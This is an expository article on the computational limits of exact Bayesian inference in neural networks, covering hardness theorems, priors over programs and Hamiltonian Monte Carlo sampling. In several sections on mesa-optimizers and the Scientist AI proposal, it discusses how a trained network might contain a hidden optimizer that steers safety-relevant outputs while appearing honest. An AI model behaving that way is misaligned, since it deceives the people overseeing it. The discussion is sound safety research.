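# Computational limits of exact Bayesian inference in large neural networks

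## What would exact Bayesian inference over a text corpus compute?

Bayesian inference learns from data by assigning a probability to each of a set of hypotheses about what produced the data, then revising those probabilities by a fixed rule as more data arrive. A forecast averages over all the hypotheses in proportion to their revised probabilities. Inference is exact if this calculation has no error beyond rounding. The calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic for a coin, but no computer can do it for the enormous text collections used to train large language models. The neural networks in those models make their forecasts using approximations that take less computation. Statisticians have long studied how good such approximations are. AI safety researchers also study whether the gap between the exact and approximate answers leaves room for a network to pursue goals of its own.

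### From prior to forecast

Write h for a hypothesis and D for the data. The prior, P(h), is the probability of h before the data arrive. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability that h assigns to the data that actually turned up. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the evidence, P(D), which is the total probability of the data summed over all hypotheses:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

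P(D) = the sum of P(D | h) × P(h) over every h

The left-hand side of the first line, P(h | D), is the posterior: the probability of each hypothesis once the data have had their say. To forecast a new observation x, one averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. This average is the posterior predictive:

P(x | D) = the sum of P(x | h, D) × P(h | D) over every h

Suppose a drawer holds two coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads with probability 0.8. Someone picks a coin at random, so each has a prior of 0.5. They toss it four times and get 1, 1, 1, 0, where 1 is heads. The likelihood of this sequence is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 under the fair coin and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1024 under the biased coin. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.03125 and 0.0512, and their sum, 0.08245, is the evidence. The posterior of the biased coin is therefore 0.0512 / 0.08245 = 0.621,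 and that of the fair coin is 0.379. The probability that the next toss lands heads is 0.379 × 0.5 + 0.621 × 0.8 = 0.686.

The 68.6% probability of heads is a mixture of the two coins' probabilities, and matches neither coin, because we don't know which one is on the table. A forecaster who picked the better-fitting coin would predict an 80% chance of heads.

That shortcut can go badly wrong with little data. Tewari's Cambridge lecture *Discrete Binary Distributions* (2025) lets the coin's chance of heads be any number between 0 and 1, then considers a single toss that lands heads. The best-fitting coin is then one that never lands tails. Averaging over all possible coins with a flat prior instead gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss lands heads, and a prior concentrated around fairness gives 4/7. Both answers are exact, but they differ because the priors differ, so an exact answer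 can still be wrong if the prior or the list of hypotheses is poor. Exact inference takes very little computation in this example, because for a suitable family of priors the whole update consists of adding the observed heads to one counter and the observed tails to another.

The evidence for a sequence is also the product of the probabilities that a Bayesian forecaster assigns to each outcome in turn. A forecaster who sees the sequence 1, 1, 1, 0 one toss at a time, updating after each, assigns the successive outcomes probabilities of 0.65, 0.685, 0.716 and 0.259. Their product, before rounding, is 0.08245, which matches the evidence computed earlier. The same formulas apply when words replace tosses. The data are then the text so far, x is the next word, and the posterior predictive is the ideal next-word forecast relative to the chosen prior and hypotheses.

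### What counts as a hypothesis

A text corpus leaves at least three candidates for what the hypotheses are, whereas with the coins the choice was obvious. Results about one candidate often don't carry over to another.

A hypothesis can be a set of hidden facts about the world that explain why the text exists. For example, a corpus might contain forty articles stating that a certain drug lowers blood pressure. One hypothesis is that the drug works and the writers reported honest trials. Another is that it does nothing and the manufacturer paid for the articles. Both may predict the forty-first article about equally well, but they make different predictions about what will happen to a patient who takes the drug. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use hypotheses of this kind, which they call theories. Each theory is a causal account of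 the data, and its prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down. They distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true" and treat the truth of X as one possible cause of the writing. A posterior over such theories can therefore give a probability that the drug works.

A hypothesis can also be a setting of a network's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how the network turns its input into its output. Each complete setting defines a different forecaster, and its likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the successive words of the corpus. The prior might be a bell curve around zero for every weight. Exact inference would average the forecasts of every possible setting, weighted by each setting's posterior probability. According to Bengio and colleagues, most earlier work that combined deep learning with Bayesian methods tried to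 represent this posterior. Whatever a setting encodes about drugs is spread over its weights, with no separate statement such as "the drug works", and its forecasts are about what people write next.

Lastly, a hypothesis can be a computer program that outputs the corpus. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, covers all programs and gives a program of length L bits a weight of about 2^−L. This hypothesis space is the largest of the three because it includes every computable process that could have generated the text, even a simulation of a world with writers in it. It is also the least practical, because some programs never halt and no general method can identify all of them.

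An agent can appear in all three spaces, but it is a different thing in each. Among hidden facts, it is a character in the story, such as the manufacturer who pays for articles. In a weight setting, it would be something the network itself computes. In a program, it could be an inhabitant of the simulated world. Anyone arguing that the posterior gives little weight to "agents" has to specify which kind they mean.

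### How a language model is trained

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text (in practice, to each token, which is a word or piece of a word). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". Training usually scores these predictions by log loss, also known as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If that word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If the model had given "all" a probability of only 0.04, the loss would have been 3.2. The true probabilities give the lowest average log loss, which makes it a natural training target. The text itself supplies the correct next words, so nobody has to label the data. Teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) call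 this self-supervised training.

Gradient descent does the adjusting. For each batch of text, the training software computes the gradient, which records how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

Training stops after a very large number of such steps and leaves one setting of the weights. Since the total log loss on the corpus is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, training looks for a setting that fits well, much as the forecaster above picked the better-fitting coin, and does not average over settings. Bengio and colleagues object on safety grounds that when several explanations fit the data equally well, ordinary training does not penalize a learner for putting all its belief in one of them, so the learner can become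 overconfident about whether an action is harmful.

A network trained on many sequences from the two-coin drawer would get its lowest loss by assigning heads a probability of 0.686 after 1, 1, 1, 0, because that is how often such sequences continue with a head. Its output would match the Bayesian average over hypotheses about the coin, even though training would have chosen a single setting of the weights instead of averaging over hypotheses about them.

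### P, NP and #P

Claims about what "no computer can do" usually rest on classifying problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. For example, an algorithm can quickly check whether a particular assignment of true-or-false values makes a logical formula true, but nobody knows a method that always finds such an assignment quickly. #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, such as how many assignments make the formula true. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. A problem is NP-hard or #P-hard if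 a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that no such methods exist, though nobody has proved it. Hardness results for exact inference involve #P because the evidence in Bayes' rule is a sum over all hypotheses, which is a kind of weighted count. These results concern exact answers in the worst case, and some #P-hard counts have fast randomised approximations.

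### Heuristics, search and goals

If a network cannot carry out the sum, the simplest substitute is a heuristic, a rule that gives good answers on common inputs without the full calculation. For the two coins, one such rule is to predict heads with probability 0.7 if most tosses so far were heads, and 0.55 otherwise. After four tosses, this rule is never off by more than about 0.06, but it can fail on longer sequences. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it still gives 0.7, although the biased coin has almost no posterior probability and the exact forecast is 0.50.

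A network might instead contain a learned search procedure that generates candidates, scores them and selects among them. The standard terms for this come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through weights for a low loss. A trained network that itself runs an optimization process is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being the proposed opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses is its mesa-objective. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective. Training finds one that scores well, and it may diverge from the training loss on unfamiliar inputs.

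Behaviour alone does not show whether something is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, because its human designer did the searching. They also warn against reading "mesa-optimizer" as a small agent inside a network. The term applies to the whole network and describes the algorithm it implements.

The safety worry is about something narrower, a goal-directed subsystem, which is a part of a network that consistently selects the network's outputs for their effect on some outcome across different situations. A network can perform a learned search without having such a subsystem. For example, a translation network might generate several candidate sentences and keep the one closest in meaning to the original, but that search does not depend on what the reader does next. A large enough bundle of heuristics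 might also steer towards one outcome without any search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to expect coherent objectives, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

Bengio and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a system is goal-directed if it breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. On their account, an image classifier trained on log loss has no such preference, but one that artificially puts double weight on one class does. Under the narrower definition, the double-weighted classifier is biased but contains no goal-directed subsystem, because it does not select its answers for their effects. The narrower definition is more useful for approximation errors, since almost any approximation is biased in some direction.

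Predicting an agent is also different from being one. When a weak player is to move, a good forecaster of chess moves will put high probability on the blunder that such players make, while a system trying to win would never choose it. The forecaster has to model the player's aims to predict well, but it treats them only as facts about the player. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that a model trained only to predict human text becomes goal-directed in use if surrounding software states a goal in the prompt, samples what a person with that goal would write, and carries it out.

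### Why exactness would matter

Exact Bayesian inference matters for safety because the hypotheses, the prior and the data fully determine its forecasts. In the two-coin example, the forecast after 1, 1, 1, 0 is 0.686, regardless of who would benefit from a different number. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds on this property in its Scientist AI proposal, a design for a predictor with no stake in the outcomes of its forecasts.

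The property has two known exceptions. The first occurs when a question assumes something to which the model gives probability zero. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, and any answer is consistent with it. The second occurs when publishing a forecast changes the event, as when a forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run on the bank. Several forecasts could then each come true if published. In both cases, choosing one answer requires an additional rule.

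A real network only approximates the exact predictor. If it outputs 0.71 where the exact figure is 0.686, the difference comes from something in the network's weights, not from the prior and the data. Most such errors probably result from limited size and training and point in no particular direction. But Bengio and colleagues, who grant that exact inference is typically intractable, have a remaining concern that the weights could contain an optimizer that gives generally coherent explanations while steering the outputs on which safety depends. An exact predictor working from the same prior and data would have no errors that could conceal such steering.

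## Why can the posterior not be computed exactly?

The evidence in the two-coin example was a sum of two terms, because there was one unknown with two possible values. Each further yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of combinations, so k unknowns give a sum of 2^k terms. In the drug example, the unknowns might be whether the drug works, whether each trial was honest and whether the manufacturer paid each writer. A corpus that covers thousands of drugs, wars and marriages has far more than 300 such unknowns, but even 300 give about 2 × 10^90 terms, which is too many to add up one by one. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

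A long sum can still be easy to compute. If the 300 unknowns are coin tosses that don't influence each other or any common observation, the sum splits into a product of 300 two-term sums, which a pocket calculator can handle. A proof that exact inference is hard must rule out every such rearrangement. Computer scientists do this by encoding a logic problem in the probabilities.

### Counting solutions with Bayes' rule

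The formula (a or b or c) and (not-a or b or not-c) has three variables, each either true or false, so there are eight possible assignments. The first bracket is false only if all three variables are false, and the second only if a and c are true and b is false. The other six assignments satisfy the formula.

Suppose a fair coin toss sets each letter to true or false, and we observe only that the formula is true. Each assignment has a prior of 1/8. The likelihood is 1 for the six assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 for the other two, so the evidence is 6/8. Since b is true in four of the six, its posterior probability is 4/6, or 2/3. Multiplying the evidence by 8 gives the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing the evidence also solves a counting problem.

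The same construction works for any formula. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, sets it out for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with a node for each variable, arrows from causes to effects, and a table giving the probability of each variable's values for every setting of its direct causes (its "parents"). Each letter in the formula becomes a fair coin. Each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a node whose table copies the rule for that connective. If the formula has n letters, the final node is true with probability

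number of satisfying assignments / 2^n

The network is not much larger than the formula, so building it takes little time. A method that computed the evidence in polynomial time for every Bayesian network could therefore count the solutions of every formula, and so solve every problem in #P, in polynomial time.

Computing only posteriors, without the evidence, does not help. In the example, b is true with posterior probability 2/3. If b is true, a is true with probability 1/2, and if both are true, c is true with probability 1/2. The product of these probabilities, 1/6, is the posterior probability that all three are true. All solutions are equally probable here, so there are six. The same method recovers the count for any formula that has a solution, using one posterior per letter.

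### What the hardness theorems cover

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His result needs only a yes-or-no version of the construction above. The final node has a probability above zero if and only if the formula has a solution, so computing that probability shows whether a solution exists. In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993; journal version 1996), Roth reduced inference in belief networks (another name for Bayesian networks) to counting satisfying assignments. He proved that this counting is intractable even for very simple formulas, such as monotone formulas, which contain no "not". Making every letter true always solves a monotone formula, but counting all its solutions is hard even if each bracket is short and each letter appears only a few times.

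Inference can be hard even in a simple network. *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, by Kwisthout and de Campos, describes two-layer networks with fair coins on top and "or" nodes underneath. Deciding whether a probability in such a network exceeds a given threshold is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

These theorems apply to exact answers, but most users would settle for a good estimate. Whether an estimate is easier to compute depends on the quantity and the type of error guarantee. Under an absolute guarantee, the estimate is within a fixed distance of the true value, such as 0.01, while under a relative guarantee it is within a fixed factor, such as 2.

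When there are no observations to condition on, it takes little computation to estimate a probability within a fixed absolute error. To estimate how often the formula comes out true, one can toss the coins many times and record the fraction of rounds in which it does. By Chebyshev's inequality, 50,000 rounds are enough to get within 0.01 of the true probability at least 95% of the time, however many letters the formula has. Guaranteeing a relative error is intractable even here, because an estimate within a constant factor of the true probability is zero only when that probability is zero, so it would again show whether a solution exists. As Kwisthout points out, this follows from Cooper's proof. Guaranteeing a very small absolute error is also hard, since with an error below 1/2^(n+1) one could round to the nearest multiple of 1/2^n and recover the exact number of solutions.

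Posteriors are harder to estimate. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an absolute error below 1/2 for posteriors in arbitrary Bayesian networks. Answering "0.5" to every question already guarantees an error of at most 1/2, so under the same assumption no efficient method can guarantee a better worst-case error than this constant answer. According to Kwisthout, Dagum and Luby's proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents per variable. Guaranteeing a bound on the relative error is also hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that an efficient randomised method with a high probability of success would give every problem in NP an efficient randomised algorithm, which few complexity theorists believe is possible.

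A small construction (not Dagum and Luby's own) shows how an observation can make estimation much harder. It adds a switch s and ten spare coins to a formula. The new, larger formula is true exactly when either s is on and the original formula is true, or s is off and every letter and spare coin is true. Suppose we observe that the larger formula is true. If the original has no solution, only the second case is possible, so s is certainly off. If the original has even one solution, the first case covers at least 1,024 assignments, because the spare coins can land in any way, while the second covers only one. The posterior probability that s is on is therefore either 0 or at least 1024/1025, and adding more spare coins brings the second value arbitrarily close to 1. Even a rough estimate of this probability would reveal whether the original formula has a solution.

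Rejection sampling, the obvious sampling method, fails here because it needs too many runs. It simulates the network many times, discards every run that disagrees with the observation, and averages over the rest. The number of runs it needs is inversely proportional to the probability of the observation. This is fine if one run in ten agrees, but for a formula with 300 variables and one solution, the method discards practically every run.

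| Quantity | Error guarantee | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with nothing observed | Fixed distance, such as 0.01 | Easy by sampling |
| Probability with nothing observed | Constant factor | NP-hard |
| Posterior | Any fixed distance below 0.5 | NP-hard |
| Posterior | Constant factor | NP-hard |
| Posterior after an observation that is not rare | Fixed distance | Easy by sampling |
| Posterior with few observations and no extreme probabilities | Constant factor | Easy by sampling |

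Text is a hard case because any particular long passage is very improbable. If a model gives each word of a 1,000-word article a probability of 0.1, the whole article has a probability of 10^−1000. An estimate with an absolute error of 0.01 is useless for a number that small, and rejection sampling would need about 10^1000 simulated articles to produce one match. Practical methods therefore update word by word or use another shortcut, and they give up the general guarantee of accuracy.

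### Does approximation solve the problem?

*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) argues that accepting inexact answers does not, in general, make Bayesian inference fast. If so, these theorems matter even if brains and computers only ever approximate Bayes. The letter responds to work in cognitive science, where many researchers model perception and language learning as Bayesian inference and concede that the exact version is intractable, but assume that an approximate version must be feasible. It accepts that minds probably use quick, inexact procedures.

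The letter's main example is the most probable explanation, which is the assignment of true or false to every hypothesis that has the highest posterior probability. Finding it is NP-hard, as is finding an assignment whose probability is close to the highest, or one that reaches any fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1. These results are about finding one explanation, but forecasting needs an average over all of them, so the letter's theorems don't carry over directly to the posterior predictive. Dagum and Luby's theorem comes much closer to covering the posterior predictive because it is about the posterior probabilities themselves.

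Approximate inference programs can finish in seconds despite these hardness results. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the problems people give these programs belong to an easier subset. The restriction to that subset makes the computation feasible, and on some subsets even exact inference is feasible. A claim that a system approximates Bayesian inference efficiently is therefore incomplete without a description of the inputs it covers.

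Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) showed in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* that several relaxed versions of counting, adopted in the hope of keeping both speed and guarantees, bring no real gain in efficiency in complexity-theoretic terms. In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) asks what it means to claim that a mind approximates one computation by executing another, and finds problems with three possible readings. The question applies equally to a trained network that relies on heuristics.

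### Which networks are easy

The clearest easy case is a chain, in which each unknown influences only the next one and the observation beside it. Suppose a chain has 300 yes-or-no unknowns. The sum still has 2^300 terms, but one can work from left to right and keep only two running totals, one for each value of the current unknown. Write f(x) for the total when the current unknown has value x. The next totals are

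new f(y) = P(observation | y) × the sum of f(x) × P(y | x) over both values of x

Each step takes six multiplications, so the whole chain takes 1,800. The result is exact. The saving is possible because, given the value of the current unknown, everything to its left is independent of everything to its right. The same idea works for trees, and for networks in which at most one path joins any two variables, provided that no variable has many parents.

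Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. To find it, one links every pair of variables that share an effect, ignores the directions of the arrows, and adds links until every loop of more than three variables has a shortcut across it. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group of variables that are all linked to each other, when the added links are chosen to keep that group as small as possible. A simple chain has a treewidth of 1. For each such group, the standard exact algorithm keeps a table with one entry for every joint setting of its variables. The running time therefore grows linearly with the size of the network but exponentially with its treewidth. With yes-or-no variables, a treewidth of 20 gives tables of about two million entries, which a laptop can handle easily, while a treewidth of 200 gives tables of about 3 × 10^60.

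Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) showed in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that no algorithm can perform inference in arbitrary Bayesian networks of large treewidth in polynomial time unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that deciding whether a logical formula with three variables per clause can be satisfied takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, but it is widely used. Their proof converts constraint satisfaction problems into Bayesian networks while raising the treewidth by at most a small constant, so a fast inference method would also solve those problems fast. They leave open whether some networks of large treewidth have some other property that an algorithm could exploit.

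Another way to make inference easier is to restrict the probabilities instead of the diagram. The reduction from logic needs nodes that compute "and" or "or" exactly, and such nodes have probabilities of 0 and 1. The same construction fails if every variable stays fairly random whatever the values of its parents. Dagum and Luby proved in 1997 that sampling can then approximate posteriors to within a chosen factor in polynomial time, provided that few variables are observed. Huggins concludes that determinism is the obstacle. An earlier algorithm by Dagum and Chavez, in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (1993), uses a similar idea, and its running time depends on the combined strength of all the dependencies in the network. Kwisthout notes that calculating this strength normally requires the posteriors that the algorithm is meant to estimate. Exact inference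 remains #P-hard even when the probabilities are restricted in these ways.

Text most obviously violates the condition on the number of observations, since every word in the corpus is an observation. Text also contains many near-certainties, such as a closing bracket following an opening one, or the capital of France staying the same from one page to the next.

### What the theorems leave open about natural text

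These theorems are worst-case results. They show that every efficient method must fail on some networks, but not how common those networks are. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* gives the same caution and cites conditional independence (the property that made the chain easy) as an example of structure that inference methods can often exploit. The proofs by Cooper, Roth, and Dagum and Luby do not rule out the possibility that most sentences in most books pose inference problems that are easy to solve exactly, given a sensible choice of hypotheses.

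There is reason to doubt that exact inference is this easy for a whole corpus. Its treewidth is unknown because there is no agreed network of the causes behind it, but facts about the world don't form a chain in which each affects only the next. Whether the drug works affects both the first article and the fortieth, as does everything else the articles have in common. A left-to-right calculation would have to keep a running total for every combination of such facts that are still unsettled. Forty unsettled yes-or-no facts would require 2^40 totals, or about a trillion. People write without doing any such calculation, but that is little evidence that inference is easy, because producing a text can be far easier than working out what lay behind it.

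When the hypotheses are a network's weights, the sum over hypotheses becomes an integral over billions of continuous variables, and the practical question is whether one can draw samples from the posterior. When the hypotheses are computer programs, the first problem is whether the sum can be computed at all, even with unlimited time.

### Programs that never finish

Treat the corpus as a string x of zeros and ones. Under the universal prior, the evidence for x is

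M(x) = the sum of 2^−L over every program whose output begins with x

where L is the program's length in bits. The forecast that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). To compute M(x), one could run all programs side by side, giving each a few steps in turn, and add a program's weight to the total as soon as it has printed x. The total rises towards M(x) and never overshoots. The snag is knowing when to stop, because a short program that has run silently for a billion steps may still print x on the next one. Since short programs carry a lot of weight, the missing part might be large.

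Even a method that runs no programs cannot compute the universal forecasts. Suppose some program could compute them. A second program could then repeatedly compute the forecast for the next bit and print whichever bit has the lower probability. If this second program has length L, M assigns a probability of at least 2^−L to the string it prints, however long. But each printed bit had a forecast probability of at most 1/2, so after n bits that probability is at most 2^−n. These bounds contradict each other once n exceeds L, so no program can compute the forecasts.

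The argument also rules out approximate forecasts. If the forecasts were always within 0.1 of the true values, the bit with the lower estimate would have a true probability of at most 0.6, and repeated multiplication by 0.6 also eventually falls below 2^−L. The same argument works for any guaranteed error below 1/2. Dagum and Luby found the same limit for Bayesian networks, but here it does not depend on any unproved assumption about P and NP, and unlimited computing time would not remove it.

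The sum becomes computable if one includes only programs of at most L bits and stops each after T steps. There are about 2^(L+1) bit strings of that length or less, so running them all takes on the order of 2^L × T steps. A limit of 300 bits is less than 40 bytes, hardly enough for a line of ordinary code, but it again gives about 2 × 10^90, now multiplied by T. Nobody knows a general shortcut that avoids the search. The limits also change the answer, because they exclude any program that needs T + 1 steps to print the corpus.

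Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, proposed in 2002, replaces the hard cut-off with a gradual penalty. For programs of the same length, one that takes twice as long to print the data has about half the weight. In phase i, his procedure runs each program of length L (for every L up to i) for 2^(i−L) steps and gives whatever it finds a weight of 2^−i. All later phases together add at most 2^−i to the evidence, so one can stop once this bound is below the tolerable error. The speed prior can therefore be computed to any accuracy, unlike the universal prior.

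The method is still far from practical, because the work doubles with each phase and a text whose evidence is about 2^−300 needs more than 300 phases before the error is smaller than the evidence itself. The penalty on slow hypotheses also changes the forecasts. A hypothesis that explains the corpus by simulating a whole world in detail loses weight because the simulation is slow, which bears on whether agents inside simulated worlds could influence an ideal predictor. But the penalty does not make the right hypothesis quick to find.

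### A product followed by its factors

Exact Bayesian prediction can require factoring a number. Suppose the author of a cryptography primer writes sentences like "8,633 is the product of two primes, 89 and 97" by picking two primes at random from some range and always printing the product first, then the smaller prime, then the larger. The hypotheses are pairs of primes. Once the product has appeared, the likelihood is 1 for a pair that multiplies to 8,633 and 0 for every other pair. Since 8,633 has only one prime factorisation, the posterior puts all its weight on 89 and 97. The ideal next-word prediction after "two primes," is therefore "89" with probability 1, and computing it means finding a factor of 8,633.

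Factoring 8,633 by trial division takes at most 24 divisions, one for each prime up to 89. Encryption systems have long used products of 617 digits. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number that had been set as a public challenge, using about 2,700 years of processor time spread over many machines. No known algorithm for ordinary computers factors large numbers in polynomial time. With a machine that exactly forecast pages of such products and their prime factors, one could factor a number by typing in the product and reading off the digits of the smaller prime one by one. Forecasts within 0.4 of the ideal would also suffice, since the correct digit would always have a probability of at least 0.6.

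This example is weaker than the theorems about Bayesian networks in that nobody has shown factoring to be NP-hard, and most experts doubt that it is. A sufficiently large quantum computer could also factor efficiently with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. But the example is stronger in another way, because its typical instances are hard, not just rare and contrived ones. The product of two large primes picked at random by a sensible procedure is almost always hard to factor, which is why people relied on factoring for encryption. Worst-case theorems leave open the possibility that natural text avoids the hard problems, but people do write text like this example.

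Someone can write the product of two large primes followed by the primes themselves in a fraction of a second, by picking the primes first and multiplying them, but recovering the primes from the product is hard. Huggins notes that, more generally, under reasonable assumptions there are distributions that can be sampled in polynomial time but whose probabilities cannot be computed efficiently. The speed prior does not remove this difficulty. A program that contains the two primes and prints their product followed by the primes is short and fast, so the speed prior gives it plenty of weight. Once the corpus contains enough examples to establish the pattern, the ideal forecast under the speed prior also puts nearly all its probability on the true factors. The right program runs quickly, but finding it among all the programs that contain other primes is as hard as factoring.

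A predictor with limited computation can still sensibly spread its probability evenly over the roughly 2^1013 primes of the right size for a 617-digit product. Its log loss on the smaller prime is then about 700, while the ideal predictor's is zero. Given the smaller prime, the larger one follows by long division, so both predictors have zero loss on it. If the primes came first and the product last, the limited predictor would match the ideal one throughout, because multiplication is easy. The exact probability of the three numbers together is the same in either order.

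## Can the posterior over a network's weights be sampled?

When the hypotheses are the possible values of a network's weights, the evidence is an integral with one dimension per weight. Some integrals of this kind have a formula. For example, if a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and both the noise and the prior are bell curves, then the posterior is also a bell curve. Its centre and width can be computed with a few matrix operations.

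A neural network loses this property because weights in one layer multiply weights in the next. For example, a network might have two weights, a and b, and output a × b × x. If the data show that the output should be about 1 when x is 1, the pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1) all fit, so the posterior forms two curved ridges instead of a single hump. Larger networks also apply a nonlinear function after each layer. Reordering the units in a layer together with their weights changes none of the outputs, so a layer of 1,024 units has more than 10^2,600 equivalent orderings. Nobody has a general formula for integrals over such shapes, and adding up heights on a grid is as infeasible as adding up the 2^300 terms of the earlier sum.

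Sampling avoids computing the integral. If one could draw settings of the weights from the posterior, the average of their forecasts would approach the posterior predictive. With 100 independent draws, the standard error of any forecast probability is at most 0.05, however many weights the network has. Making the draws is the hard part. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods make each sample by randomly changing the previous one. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the main methods of this type need only a function proportional to the posterior. The likelihood times the prior is such a function, so these methods don't need to compute the evidence.

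### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over a landscape, as *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021) describes. The particle's position is the complete list of weights, w, and the height of the landscape at that position is

U(w) = −log likelihood − log prior

so probable weights lie in the valleys. The algorithm repeats this cycle:

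1. Give the particle a random momentum p, drawn from a bell curve.
2. Move it by a series of "leapfrog" steps of size ε. In each one, subtract ε/2 times the gradient of U from p, add ε × p to w, then subtract ε/2 times the gradient at the new position from p.
3. Compare the total energy, U(w) + p²/2, at the start and the end. If it fell, keep the new weights. If it rose by d, keep them with probability e^−d, and otherwise record the old weights again.

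For a single weight whose posterior is a standard bell curve, U is w²/2 and its gradient is w. Suppose the algorithm starts at w = 1 with p = 0.5 and takes one step of size 0.5. The momentum falls to 0.25, the weight moves to 1.125, and the momentum falls again to about −0.031. The energy rises from 0.625 to 0.633, so the algorithm keeps the move with probability 0.992.

A frictionless particle conserves its energy, so with infinitely small steps the test would accept every move. The test corrects for the error that finite steps introduce. U enters the test only as a difference between the two ends of a move, so the evidence, which would add the same constant at both ends, cancels. In the long run, the particle spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. But the algorithm doesn't show how long that takes, and a particle that starts in one valley may need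 an impractically long time to reach another.

### Sixty million passes over the data

Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on modern networks, computing every gradient over the whole training set. One network, a ResNet-20 with roughly 270,000 weights, classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Another classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Each posterior sample for the ResNet-20 took 70,248 leapfrog steps, with a new gradient at every step. The whole ResNet-20 experiment used about 60 million passes over the data on 512 of Google's TPU chips, whereas ordinary training of such a network takes a few hundred passes.

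Averaging over the HMC samples classified about 90% of the test photographs correctly, compared with about 83% for a single network trained in the ordinary way and about 88% for an ensemble of such networks. Averaging over the posterior therefore helped, but the ensemble achieved most of the gain with a tiny fraction of the computation.

HMC did surprisingly poorly when the test data differed in kind from the training data, for example when noise or blur corrupted the photographs. This can happen even with exact inference. If a certain pixel was always dark in training, the data don't constrain the weights attached to it, so their posterior is as wide as their prior. Noise in that pixel then adds random values to the prediction.

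The experiment also bears on a dispute about whether the exact posterior is worth having. To "temper" a posterior is to raise it to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. A temperature below 1 concentrates the probability on the best-fitting weights. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues found that networks predicted better at temperatures well below 1, a result known as the cold posterior effect. If the posterior at T = 1 is right, cooling it should not help, so the result implied a problem with the prior, the likelihood or the sampler. Izmailov and colleagues found little evidence of the effect in their own runs and attributed it largely to data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped or mirrored copies of the training images. The usual likelihood does not properly count the information in these copies, and this makes a colder posterior look better. That explanation fits their image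 experiments, but it does not show that the standard bell-curve prior is good.

Izmailov and colleagues checked how exact this reference was by running several chains from different starting points and comparing the variation between chains with the variation within each. The ratio is close to 1 when the chains agree. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the forecast probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDb. It was also below 1.1 for most individual weights, but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space. Part of this disagreement is harmless, because chains that settle in reordered copies of the same network make identical forecasts. The rest might matter, because the correct average depends on how long a chain spends in each region of weight space, and several chains could agree in their forecasts while all spending too little time in the regions with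 the most posterior probability. The results are therefore best treated as a very good approximation whose remaining error nobody has measured.

### The cost for a language model

Computing a gradient over a full text corpus takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. For a model with 10^11 weights and a corpus of 10^13 tokens, that is 6 × 10^24 operations. Ordinary training passes over most of its text about once, so an entire training run takes about as much computation as one leapfrog step.

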